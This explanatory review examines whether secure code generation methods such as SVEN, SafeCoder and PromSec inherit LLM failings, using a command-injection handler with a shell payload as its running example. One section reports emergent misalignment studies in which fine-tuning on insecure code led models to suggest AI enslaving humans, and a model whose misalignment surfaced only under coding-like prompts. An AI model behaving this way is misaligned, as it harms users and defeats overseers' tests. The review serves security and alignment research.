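# Do secure code generation methods inherit the general failings of large language models?

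## How do secure code generation methods work, and how are they scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, now write code for millions of software developers. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. Secure code generation aims to make models produce fewer vulnerabilities, rather than to find them afterward. Researchers have tried changing the model's training, the prompt, or the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Any such technique is called a hardening method. A model with one applied is a hardened model, and the same model without it is the base model. Vulnerable code is still a problem. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) cites studies that consistently found security weaknesses in generated code that looked functional.

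Language models also have failings beyond security. They hallucinate, presenting something false or non-existent as real, such as a software package nobody has published. They are prone to sycophancy, deferring to a user's stated view or wish when accuracy or good practice calls for something else. And they learn shortcuts, relying on surface features that accompanied the right answer in training but do not make it right. A hardening method works on a model that already has these failings and usually changes only a small part of its behaviour. It could leave all of them in place, and any of them could reduce the gain in security. How likely that is depends on what the method changes and what its score counts.

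### One flaw and its repair

The function below is from a Python web application. It takes a username from the requested URL and looks up that user's details through the operating system.

```python
@app.route('/user')
def user_info():
    username = request.args.get('username')
    return subprocess.check_output('id ' + username, shell=True)
```

Because of `shell=True`, Python hands the whole string to the system's command shell, and the shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next. A visitor who gives the username as `alice; cat /etc/passwd` gets Alice's details and then the server's list of accounts, and could just as well have deleted files. The repair changes one line:

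```python
    return subprocess.check_output(['id', username])
```

Python now starts the program `id` directly and passes the username to it as a single argument. No shell interprets the text, so the semicolon is just part of a username that does not exist. The repair is not perfect, because a username that begins with a hyphen would reach `id` as an option, but this is a different and, here, much milder weakness. The two versions behave identically when a visitor enters a normal username, so both pass an ordinary functional test.

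The flaw is command injection, listed as CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of more than 400 numbered types of software weakness. In *PromSec*, Nazzal and Khreishah (2024) gave four base models 50 everyday programming tasks, twice each, without mentioning security. CWE-78 was the most frequent flaw in the resulting code, and no more than 40% of the programs from each of Bard, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were free of security flaws.

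A model writes either version of the handler one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the model repeats the step on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole program $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training raises this product on existing text, including huge amounts of public code, and the objective doesn't distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If enough programmers typed a quotation mark rather than a square bracket after `check_output(`, the model will too. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, attribute the insecurity of base models to this training data, which is so large that it inevitably contains a lot of unsafe code. They also found that instruction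 tuning, the usual second stage in which a model learns from example answers to follow requests, does little to fix this. Four leading instruction-tuned models at the time wrote secure code in only about 60% of cases.

### Training on pairs of flawed and fixed code

The obvious remedy is to show the model both versions of the handler and push it towards the repaired one. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, did this without altering the model's weights. Their method, SVEN, learns a prefix, a short sequence of numerical vectors that stands in for the model's internal record of text before the prompt. The model's attention mechanism draws on these vectors at every later step, as it would on real text. SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, each about 0.1% of the size of the model. To harden the model, a user loads only the secure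 prefix.

The training data consist of functions from GitHub before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability, much like the two handlers. He and Vechev observed that only the edited part determines whether the program is secure, so they give each token a mask value $m_t$ of 1 where the fix changed the code and 0 everywhere else. In the handler, only the last line would contain ones. They mask single characters in the fixed version but whole lines in the flawed version, because a fix that only adds text would otherwise leave nothing to mark there.

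The loss, the quantity that training drives down, has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + w_{CT}\,\mathcal{L}_{CT} + w_{KL}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

Write $c$ for the label of the program at hand (secure or vulnerable), $\neg c$ for the opposite label, and $h_{<t}$ for the model's internal record of the text before token $t$. The language-modelling term raises the probability of the changed tokens under the matching prefix:

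$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

It pushes the secure prefix towards `['id', username]` and the vulnerable prefix towards `'id ' + username, shell=True`. The contrastive term then compares the two prefixes on the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CT} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

If the secure and vulnerable prefixes both give the square bracket a probability of 0.6, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss on that token is 0.69. If the vulnerable prefix instead gives it 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. Unlike the language-modelling term, this term therefore rewards a gap between the two probabilities.

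The last term applies only where the mask is 0. It penalises the hardened model for departing from the base model's own probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x \mid h_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(x \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

The KL term is meant to keep the code working, but only indirectly, since computing the loss doesn't involve running or testing the code. The loss weights also need careful balancing. When He and Vechev raised the contrastive weight above 4, functional correctness deteriorated badly, and when they raised the KL weight above 1.6, they lost some control over security.

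SVEN relies on human judgement of which programs are secure. To build its training data, He and Vechev manually reviewed three existing collections of vulnerability fixes and kept 803 pairs of programs covering nine CWEs. Of these 1,606 programs, 212 concern command injection. The collections contained errors. In one, a commit (a recorded change to a code base) was labelled a security fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", although it only changed a directory name. Training on the uncurated data, which had about 19 times as many pairs, made the generated code less secure and lower in quality.

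On 18 test scenarios drawn from the same nine CWEs, 59.1% of the programs written by CodeGen-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, were secure. The secure prefix raised that share to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. A plain comment saying that the code to follow is secure had no effect. One scenario is almost the same as the handler above, a command that fetches information about a user, and there SVEN improved a good deal on the base model but stayed well short of 100%. Gains were smaller on CWEs outside the training data, where the share of secure programs rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four CWEs and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen. He and Vechev measured functional correctness separately on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with tests, where the share that CodeGen-2.7B solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

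SVEN was a method for models that complete half-written code. SafeCoder, by He and colleagues, extends the idea to instruction tuning and, unlike SVEN, changes the model's weights. Each training example has an instruction, a secure program and a flawed one. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and was prompted to describe what the code does without mentioning security. For the handler, the instruction might be "write a web route that returns system information about a given username", and the model learns to answer with the list version even though the instruction doesn't ask for secure code.

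On the secure program SafeCoder uses the same masked language-modelling loss as SVEN. On the flawed program it uses an unlikelihood loss, which grows as the model becomes more confident in the bad tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}^{vul} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1 - P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction. If the model puts a probability of 0.8 on the plus sign that joins the username to the command, that token adds 1.61 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 0.11. Each training step draws its example from either the security data or an ordinary instruction-tuning set, so the model is trained on both in the same run. He et al. credit this mixing with removing SVEN's trade-off between security and function. Without the masks, the security rate of StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, fell from 92.1% to 79.9%.

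Hand-picking pairs does not scale, so SafeCoder's second contribution is an automated pipeline for collecting them. It uses CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub that looks for vulnerabilities by reading code without running it. CodeQL works through queries, each written for a particular kind of flaw. A query for command injection, for example, looks for a route by which a visitor's text can reach a shell. Filtering 145 million GitHub commits by keyword and size of change left 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the repositories involved, and in 1,211 cases it found a flaw before the commit and none after. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465 examples, and adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 CWEs and six programming languages.

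SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to about 90% on 60 scenarios, across six models of between one and seven billion parameters. With CodeLlama-7B, ordinary instruction tuning gave 66.6% and SafeCoder 91.2%, while first-attempt success on HumanEval fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. The abstract reports an improvement of about 30%; the six gains over ordinary instruction tuning range from 21 to 30 percentage points. Most of this gain disappears on CWEs outside the training data. Of four models tested, only Mistral-7B improved appreciably (57.7% to 67.4%), and StarCoder-1B got slightly worse. CodeQL both selected the mined training pairs and graded the results, so a flaw it misses can enter the training data labelled "secure" and then pass the test.

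Even the automated search kept fewer than 500 examples out of 145 million commits. HexaCoder, which Hossein Hajipour and colleagues published in 2024, generates its own training pairs. A language model repairs flawed programs, an analyser (the "oracle" of the paper's title) checks the repairs, and those that pass are used for fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's weights. In the handler example, the analyser would flag the shell call, the language model would propose the list version, and the pair would count as a fix once the alert was gone. This method doesn't depend on programmers' published fixes, but it relies almost entirely on the analyser to judge the repairs, and a missing alert is no evidence that the repaired program still does its job.

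### Steering the model from outside

Two other methods leave the language model unchanged. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) intervenes in decoding, the step that draws tokens from the model's probabilities. (This work is often called CodeGuard+, but that is strictly the name of its test set.) Before generation, someone lists phrases that the program must contain and phrases that it must not. The test set includes the username task, which has no required phrases and three forbidden ones: a plus sign followed by the variable, a percent sign followed by the variable, and a call to `format` with the variable inside. These are common ways of inserting text into a string in Python. Once the decoder has produced `'id '`, it cannot continue with `+ username` and has to write something else, hopefully the list.

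The decoder keeps 25 partial programs at a time. At each step it extends them by sampling likely tokens, leaving out any that could lead into a forbidden phrase. It also makes copies and forces the next token of a required phrase into each. It then keeps the most probable candidates at each level of progress towards the required phrases, so that more natural candidates do not displace the forced ones. Some outputs still violate the constraints, so Fu and colleagues kept generating until they had ten programs that satisfied them, up to a limit of 100 per task.

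This method needs no training data, because the knowledge of security comes from whoever writes the constraints. Fu and colleagues think an undergraduate course in security is enough to write them. The constraints are simple, and for 42 of the 91 tasks in their test set, the constraint is to use a safe library function. But someone must still know in advance which flaw a task is likely to produce. A ban on phrases can also easily miss unsafe code. For example, a Python f-string such as `f'id {username}'` inserts the username just as dangerously but matches none of the three forbidden patterns.

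Fu and colleagues count only programs that are secure and also work. By that measure, adding constraints to the same sampling procedure raised CodeGen-2.7B from 33.8% to 51.3% and CodeLlama-34B from 49.0% to 60.9%. GPT-4 without constraints reached 47.5%, lower than both constrained models, but they had task-specific hints and GPT-4 had none. The constraints also reduced how often CodeLlama-34B passed its tests, from 81.7% to 69.8%. Fu and colleagues also tried a technique that adjusts all the tokens of a program at once instead of going from left to right. It handled small differences in punctuation poorly, such as that between "[" and "(", and only 46% of the programs it produced with StarCoder2-3B worked.

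Nazzal and Khreishah change only the prompt, which makes their method, PromSec, usable with commercial models whose weights are out of reach. It is a loop:

1. The language model writes a program from the user's prompt.
2. A static analyser, Bandit for Python or SpotBugs for Java, counts the CWEs in it. If the count is zero, the program is finished.
3. Otherwise PromSec converts the program into a graph, by default one that maps which statements can run after which.
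4. A separate neural network proposes an altered graph with fewer flaws, and PromSec turns this back into code.
5. The language model reads the repaired code and writes a prompt that could have produced it. That prompt goes back to step 1.

In the handler's case Bandit would flag the shell call, the graph network would alter the code around it, and the new prompt would with luck describe a route that passes the username as a separate argument. Formally the loop searches for the prompt

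$$p^* = \arg\min_p \big[\alpha\, k(c) + \beta\, d(c, c_0)\big]$$

where $k(c)$ is the number of CWEs the analyser finds in the new code $c$, $d(c, c_0)$ is the functional distance between the new code and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. The graph network is of the adversarial type: a generator proposes graphs, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Its training needs flawed programs but no matching fixes. Nazzal and Khreishah had noticed that there is rarely one correct fix to imitate. When they produced three clean versions of each of 100 Python programs, the clean versions differed from one another about as much as they differed from the flawed original.

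PromSec's network was trained on 500 graphs, and its loop was tested on 100 Python programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The abstract claims that PromSec resolves every vulnerability, but in the evaluation the loop removed most flaws within 20 rounds, and about 49% of the programs were clean after two. As with SafeCoder, the tool that guides the process also scores it. The link is even more direct in PromSec, because the loop stops when Bandit finds no more flaws.

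Whether PromSec preserves a program's function is harder to establish, and for most programs Nazzal and Khreishah estimated it from the similarity of the graphs before and after repair. They tested it directly on 20 programs with CWE-78 or the related CWE-89 (SQL injection) by running the old and new versions on random inputs. All 20 of PromSec's repairs behaved like the originals, compared with 11 and 5 for two baselines that put the analyser's report into the prompt. This is encouraging, but 20 specially designed programs is a small sample. When they ran the graph network without the language model, it still removed the flaws, but the programs drifted away from their intended behaviour.

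### What the scores count

These headline figures are from 2023 and 2024, and the models tested were far weaker than those in use in 2026. Later work has moved to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, as in *SecPI* (2026). Scoring has changed less than the methods, and most disputes about hardening are about scoring.

The security rate is the share of outputs in which a given checker finds no vulnerability, whether or not the code works. SVEN's version drops programs that do not compile and counts duplicates once. Fu and colleagues point out that if a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and one secure program, this method gives a score of 50%, although a developer would get a secure program only one time in ten. The checker also looks only for the flaw that the scenario targets, so the repaired handler would count as fully secure in a command-injection scenario despite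 its hyphen problem.

According to *WildCode Revisited* (2025), most studies of generated code rely primarily on static analysers, which make mistakes. He and Vechev found one official CodeQL query that missed a real flaw and another that raised a false alarm. *CWEval* (2025) also lists secure programs wrongly flagged as vulnerable among the defects of existing tests. A more serious problem is that a program can pass an analyser without doing anything. When Fu and colleagues asked a SVEN-hardened model for a function that pings a web address, one of its answers contained only comments, so it had no code that could be vulnerable.

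Function has its own standard measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task passes the tests. To estimate it, one generates $n$ programs for the task, counts the $c$ that pass, and works out how often a random draw of $k$ would contain none of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The result is averaged over all tasks. For $k=1$, the formula reduces to $c/n$. Fu and colleagues proposed secure-pass@k, which uses the same formula but replaces $c$ with the number of programs that pass both the tests and the security checks. For $k=1$, this is the secure-and-working rate.

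Suppose a model writes ten versions of the username handler. Eight pass the scanner, five pass the tests, and three do both.

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner finds nothing | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Scanner finds a flaw | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The security rate is 80%, pass@1 is 50% and secure-pass@1 is 30%. If the user draws two programs, pass@2 is $1 - \binom{5}{2}/\binom{10}{2}$, or about 78%, and secure-pass@2 is $1 - \binom{7}{2}/\binom{10}{2}$, or about 53%. Fu and colleagues also report the share of working programs that are secure, which here is three out of five, or 60%. This share is most useful to a developer who tests every program and discards those that fail, because the two working but insecure handlers would pass the tests.

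The 80% and the 50% alone don't determine the 30%. If eight of ten programs have one property and five have the other, between three and five have both, so 30% is the lowest possible overlap. This range applies only if both scores come from the same programs. The security rates for SVEN and SafeCoder come from security scenarios, while their pass@k comes from HumanEval, which contains different tasks, so the two scores put no limit on the overlap. Fu and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025) re-tested hardening by checking the same programs for both properties, and found much smaller gains.

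## What would it mean for a method to inherit a failing?

A low secure-and-working rate shows that a hardened model often fails, but not whether the base model already had those failures or the hardening caused them. A failing is inherited if the base model had it and the hardened model still has it on the same tasks. Testing for this requires definitions precise enough to count such failures.

### Three failings and a hard case

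A hallucination in code can be as small as one invented function. A model might "repair" the username handler like this:

```python
return subprocess.check_output('id ' + subprocess.escape(username), shell=True)
```

The line looks careful, but Python's `subprocess` module has no `escape` function (the real one is `shlex.quote`), so the handler crashes on every visit. Some definitions of hallucination include motive. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which concerns control over a model's persona, defines it as fabricating details in order to appear more knowledgeable. It is much easier to check whether a function exists than what a model was trying to achieve, so it is better to leave motive out when counting hallucinations.

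Detecting sycophancy, or undue deference to the user, requires comparing two answers. Suppose a user pastes in the flawed handler with the remark "I'm fairly sure `shell=True` is safe here", and the model agrees. The agreement is sycophantic if the model points out the injection when given the same code without the remark. If it misses the flaw both times, the more likely problem is weak knowledge of security. An insecure answer to an insecure request is not always sycophantic, since a teacher may have a good reason to want a vulnerable handler for a class.

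Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In the handler, the repaired line has a square bracket after `check_output(` and the flawed line does not. A model that had learned only the bracket could write this:

```python
return subprocess.check_output(['sh', '-c', 'id ' + username])
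```

The argument is now a list, as in the real repair. But `sh -c` starts a shell that runs the string, so the semicolon attack still works.

Some cases fit two definitions. Suppose a model normally rejects usernames that contain anything but letters and digits, but leaves out this check when a comment above the function reads "the gateway validates usernames, no need to check here". The model may be giving way to what the user has claimed, which would be sycophancy. Or it may have learned that phrases like "no need to check" usually sit above code without checks, which would be a shortcut. (If the comment is true, leaving out the check may even be defensible.)

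Two more prompts would help separate the explanations. The first would make the same claim in different words, such as "only letters and digits get past the gateway". If the check still disappears, the model is responding to the claim. The second would keep the original words but apply them to something irrelevant, such as the page's colour theme. If the check disappears there too, the words alone are enough to remove it. Cue inversion, the test that turns a comment such as "validate inputs" into "disable input validation", changes the words and the meaning together. A fall in security under cue inversion is therefore compatible with both failings, and it is safer to call it sensitivity to wording until someone runs the extra prompts.

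### Failings of models and failings of research

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ask in *Position* whether secure code generation methods "escape systemic LLM pitfalls". They list four concerns: leaked test problems, poisoned training data, drift caused by synthetic examples, and conclusions about large models drawn from small ones. All four are failings of research practice. Poisoned or synthetic data can damage the model as well as the evidence, but the cause is still how researchers collect their data, and better practice would remove it. Inventing a function such as `subprocess.escape` is a failing of the model itself, and better testing would not stop it.

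Elsewhere in the paper, Tessa and colleagues do raise a failing of models. They suspect that high security scores may reflect memorised surface correlations rather than reasoning about security, which is shortcut learning under another name. They do not discuss hallucination or sycophancy, so their question, read as one about models, is still mostly open. The two kinds of failing also interact, because a hardened model whose training data included the test problems will appear to have lost failings it still has.

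### The argument for inheritance

There is a simple argument that hardened models should have the failings of their base models:

1. The hardened model keeps most of the base model's weights and training.
2. The failings come from the part it keeps.
3. Hardening does not target them.

Taken literally, the first premise is close to certain. Constrained decoding, PromSec and SVEN leave every weight alone. SafeCoder does alter the model, but Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, describe its fine-tuning as LoRA. This technique freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

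$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The SafeCoder model in the audit has $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix $W$ would hold 25 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together would hold 160,000, or 0.6% as many.

The objection is that a small change to the weights can change behaviour a lot. SVEN's tiny prefix, for example, raised the share of secure programs by 33 percentage points. The premise supports the argument only if behaviour the method doesn't target stays roughly the same, and a well-known result suggests it may not.

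Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The prompts did not ask for insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for their paper in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

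Their controls matter for hardening. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), training on secure code did not produce the effect, nor did training on insecure code when the prompts presented it as educational. The answers in the educational set were identical to those in the harmful set, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The assistant's intent, as implied by the exchange, seems to have mattered too.

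Later work has reproduced the effect but suggests it is less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On the original study's 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%. With 240 prompts of their own, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. However, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a higher rate, about 50%, for the newer GPT-4.1, and finds that the breadth of the effect depends on the fine-tuning method.

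The effect does not require changing many weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a LoRA correction with $r = 1$ on risky financial advice. But they found that surface features of the data mattered a great deal. A small amount of good advice seemed to cure the model almost at once and protect it against later bad training. This apparent cure largely disappeared after they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

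None of these experiments tested a hardened model, and the main one pushed the model toward writing insecure code. The closest evidence on hardening comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), which tested four models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on Betley's secure code, and after fine-tuning on Betley's insecure code. A judge model scored the models' answers to the eight questions for alignment, from 0 to 100.

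| Model | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code left the two GPT models' scores level or slightly higher, but lowered the Qwen models' scores by 11 and 5 points. Costa and Vicente changed the Qwen models' weights less, using LoRA on them and full fine-tuning on the GPT models, although the training platforms also differed. In a separate test, the models repeatedly answered a questionnaire while playing assigned characters. Training on secure code reduced the consistency of their answers by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code. So even benign training on code can disturb behaviour unrelated to code.

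But this was plain fine-tuning, without SVEN's penalty for departing from the base model or SafeCoder's mixture of ordinary instructions, both of which should limit the spread. The published tests of SVEN and SafeCoder also used models of at most seven billion parameters, far smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment. Truthfulness may be easier to damage. In their experiments, training on insecure code worsened GPT-4o's result on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by 19.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no significant misalignment, also became less truthful in both of its training runs. TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model invents packages, but it is closer to a test of hallucination than questions about enslaving humans are.

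There is also evidence that the effects of training spread from other text to code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI for programming, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on data that contained no code. The models then wrote more vulnerable programs, though the programs worked as well as before or better. Hazardous text raised vulnerabilities by a relative 34%, more than twice the effect of benign text. A model's security behavior is evidently not separate from its other behavior, so the first premise is a weaker guide than the number of unchanged weights suggests.

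Giordani's account of emergent misalignment gives the second premise some support. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure versions gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the instruction-tuned version had learned to avoid. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code weakened the earlier alignment and let older tendencies return, though he does not claim to have proved causation. If he is right, tendencies from pretraining can survive later training that appears to have removed them.

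*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports that in OLMo-3, an open model, adding a particular direction to the internal activations of training checkpoints made their answers more sycophantic, while adding random directions of the same size did not. This suggests that a direction that can increase sycophancy forms early in training, but not that the model would be sycophantic without this intervention.

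A more serious objection is that hardening can create new failings. If most repairs of one kind in SVEN's training pairs share a surface form, such as a list in place of a string, the model may learn that form rather than why the repair is secure. That shortcut would come from the hardening data, and the base model might not have it.

The third premise is true of these methods' stated aims, but a method can reduce a failing it doesn't target. The two programs in a SVEN pair are nearly identical, which removes many possible shortcuts, because the model cannot use the variable names and comments they share to tell which one is secure. SafeCoder's instructions do not mention security, so the model has to learn to write secure code without being prompted to, and may come to depend less on such prompts. Constrained decoding could reduce hallucination if the required phrase is a call to a real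 library function.

Given this argument, it is sensible to assume that a method inherits a failing unless evidence shows otherwise. The argument is strongest for hallucination, because none of these methods systematically checks that a package or function exists, and weakest for shortcut learning, because the new training data can remove some shortcuts and add others.

### Turning the claim into measures

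Let $b$ be the share of tasks on which the base model shows a failing, and $h$ the share of the same tasks on which the hardened model shows it with the same sampling settings. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Failing | $b$ | $h$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a function that does not exist | 20% | 19% | Inherited in full |
| Accepts a false assurance about safety | 30% | 12% | Inherited but reduced |
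| Copies the form of a repair without its effect | 10% | 25% | Amplified |
| Returns only comments | 0% | 6% | Newly introduced |

How close $h$ must be to $b$ to count as "near" depends on the sample size. Two models can also fail equally often but on different tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base and hardened models each fail on 40 of 200 tasks. If they share 36 of those failures, the hardened model has kept the base model's failing. If they share only eight, the overlap is what chance alone would give ($40 \times 40 / 200$), and hardening has replaced most of the old failures with new ones. Because sampling is random, two runs of the base model will not fail on exactly the same tasks either, so the overlap between the two models should be compared with the overlap between two runs of the base model.

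Outside secure coding, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) already measures fine-tuning in this way. Its benchmark, EMERGE, runs a model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and scores eight behaviours separately, including hallucination and sycophancy, with about 400 prompts for each. It divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction, so a rise from 85% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 5% to 15%, because it is two-thirds of the largest rise possible. For hallucination and sycophancy, it also leaves refusals out of the calculation. The equivalent of a refusal in code is an empty program, which cannot call a non-existent function, so counting empty programs as successes would make $h$ look better than it is.

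The choice of prompts can also change the result. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but when the system prompt resembled the coding data, misaligned answers reappeared on two of the eight questions. A low $h$ on one style of prompt therefore does not prove that the failing is gone.

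Sensitivity to wording needs four rates. Let $n$ stand for the neutral wording and $p$ for the perturbed one, such as an inverted comment. The difference in differences is

$$D = (h_p - h_n) - (b_p - b_n)$$

The first bracket is the harm that the new wording does to the hardened model, and the second is the harm it does to the base model. Take three hardened versions of one base model, with invented rates of vulnerable programs:

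| | Neutral | Perturbed | Change | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 52% | +12 | |
| Hardened model A | 10% | 22% | +12 | 0 |
| Hardened model B | 10% | 13% | +3 | −9 |
| Hardened model C | 10% | 34% | +24 | +12 |

Model A has inherited the sensitivity in full, B has less of it and C has more. If the base model had not been sensitive to the wording at all, any clear sensitivity in a hardened model would be new.

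Rearranging the terms gives the measure a more practical meaning:

$$D = (b_n - h_n) - (b_p - h_p)$$

This is the security gain under neutral wording minus the gain under perturbed wording. Model A inherited the sensitivity but keeps its whole gain of 30 points, while C's gain falls from 30 points to 18. A failing can therefore survive hardening without reducing the gain. However, the result depends on whether changes are measured in points or in relative terms, so researchers should report all four rates. Model A's rate more than doubles while the base model's rises by less than a third, which makes A more sensitive in relative terms.

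The main results of the audit by Tessa and colleagues give only the first bracket. Under cue inversion, the security rate of CodeLlama-7B hardened with SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, so the rate of programs that CodeQL flagged rose by 8.4 points. If the inverted comments hurt the unhardened CodeLlama-7B equally, then $D$ is zero, and SafeCoder has kept a weakness the model already had without losing any of its security gain. If the comments do not affect the unhardened model, then the hardening introduced the weakness, and the comments reduced the security gain by 8.4 points.

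## Do the security gains survive when the code must also work?

Most of the hardened models that researchers have tested for both security and correctness lose their security gains when the code must also work. A program that passes a security scan but fails its functional tests is no use to a developer, and when only programs that pass both checks count, a hardened model often scores below its own base model. Fu and colleagues found that a model hardened with SVEN had a security rate of 71.91% on their test set, but a secure-pass@1, which requires code to pass both checks, of only 29.14%.

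### Four methods against their base models

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) makes a much larger comparison. It circulated earlier as *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. It tests SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and the constrained decoding of Fu and colleagues on five open models: CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B and StarCoder-1B. Only PromSec could also run on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. PromSec did not run on StarCoder, which completes code but does not follow instructions.

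Each model wrote Python for two sets of tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, with an average of 5.6 test cases each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 security-related tasks but lacked the unit tests needed for the comparison, so Dai and colleagues created them. They had another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, propose inputs, then ran the reference solutions on those inputs and kept the outputs as expected answers. The enlarged set, which they named SecCodePLT+, has 7.5 test cases per task. A program counted as secure only if none of three static analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) reported a problem.

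On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all scored well below the base models on secure-pass@1. The abstract of the 2026 version goes further and claims that many techniques degrade the base model by more than 50%. The text names two joint scores that fell that far, both PromSec's, on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The losses on the commercial models were smaller:

| BigCodeBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | with PromSec | GPT-4o | with PromSec |
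|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds nothing | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Bearer finds nothing | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Bandit finds nothing | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| pass@1 | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| secure-pass@1 | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the default model in PromSec's original evaluation. Bearer and Bandit both flagged fewer security issues in the model's code when PromSec was used, but PromSec broke so many programs that secure-pass@1 fell from 0.3219 to 0.2447, a relative loss of 24%.

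With PromSec, the share of working programs that are secure rose from 63% to 77% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 62% to 77% for GPT-4o. A developer who discards every failing program would therefore ship fewer flaws, but would also discard much more code. Some of this improvement may come from selection. If the programs that broke were mostly those with risky operations, the ones still working would look safer even if PromSec had repaired nothing.

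SecCodePLT+ is weaker evidence about the methods because its tasks are so hard. GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of the tasks, and its secure-pass@1 fell from 4.0% to 3.5% with PromSec, a difference of about six programs. Nearly all the methods failed to improve on the base models on this benchmark too. SVEN and SafeCoder cut CodeLlama's functional score by more than half.

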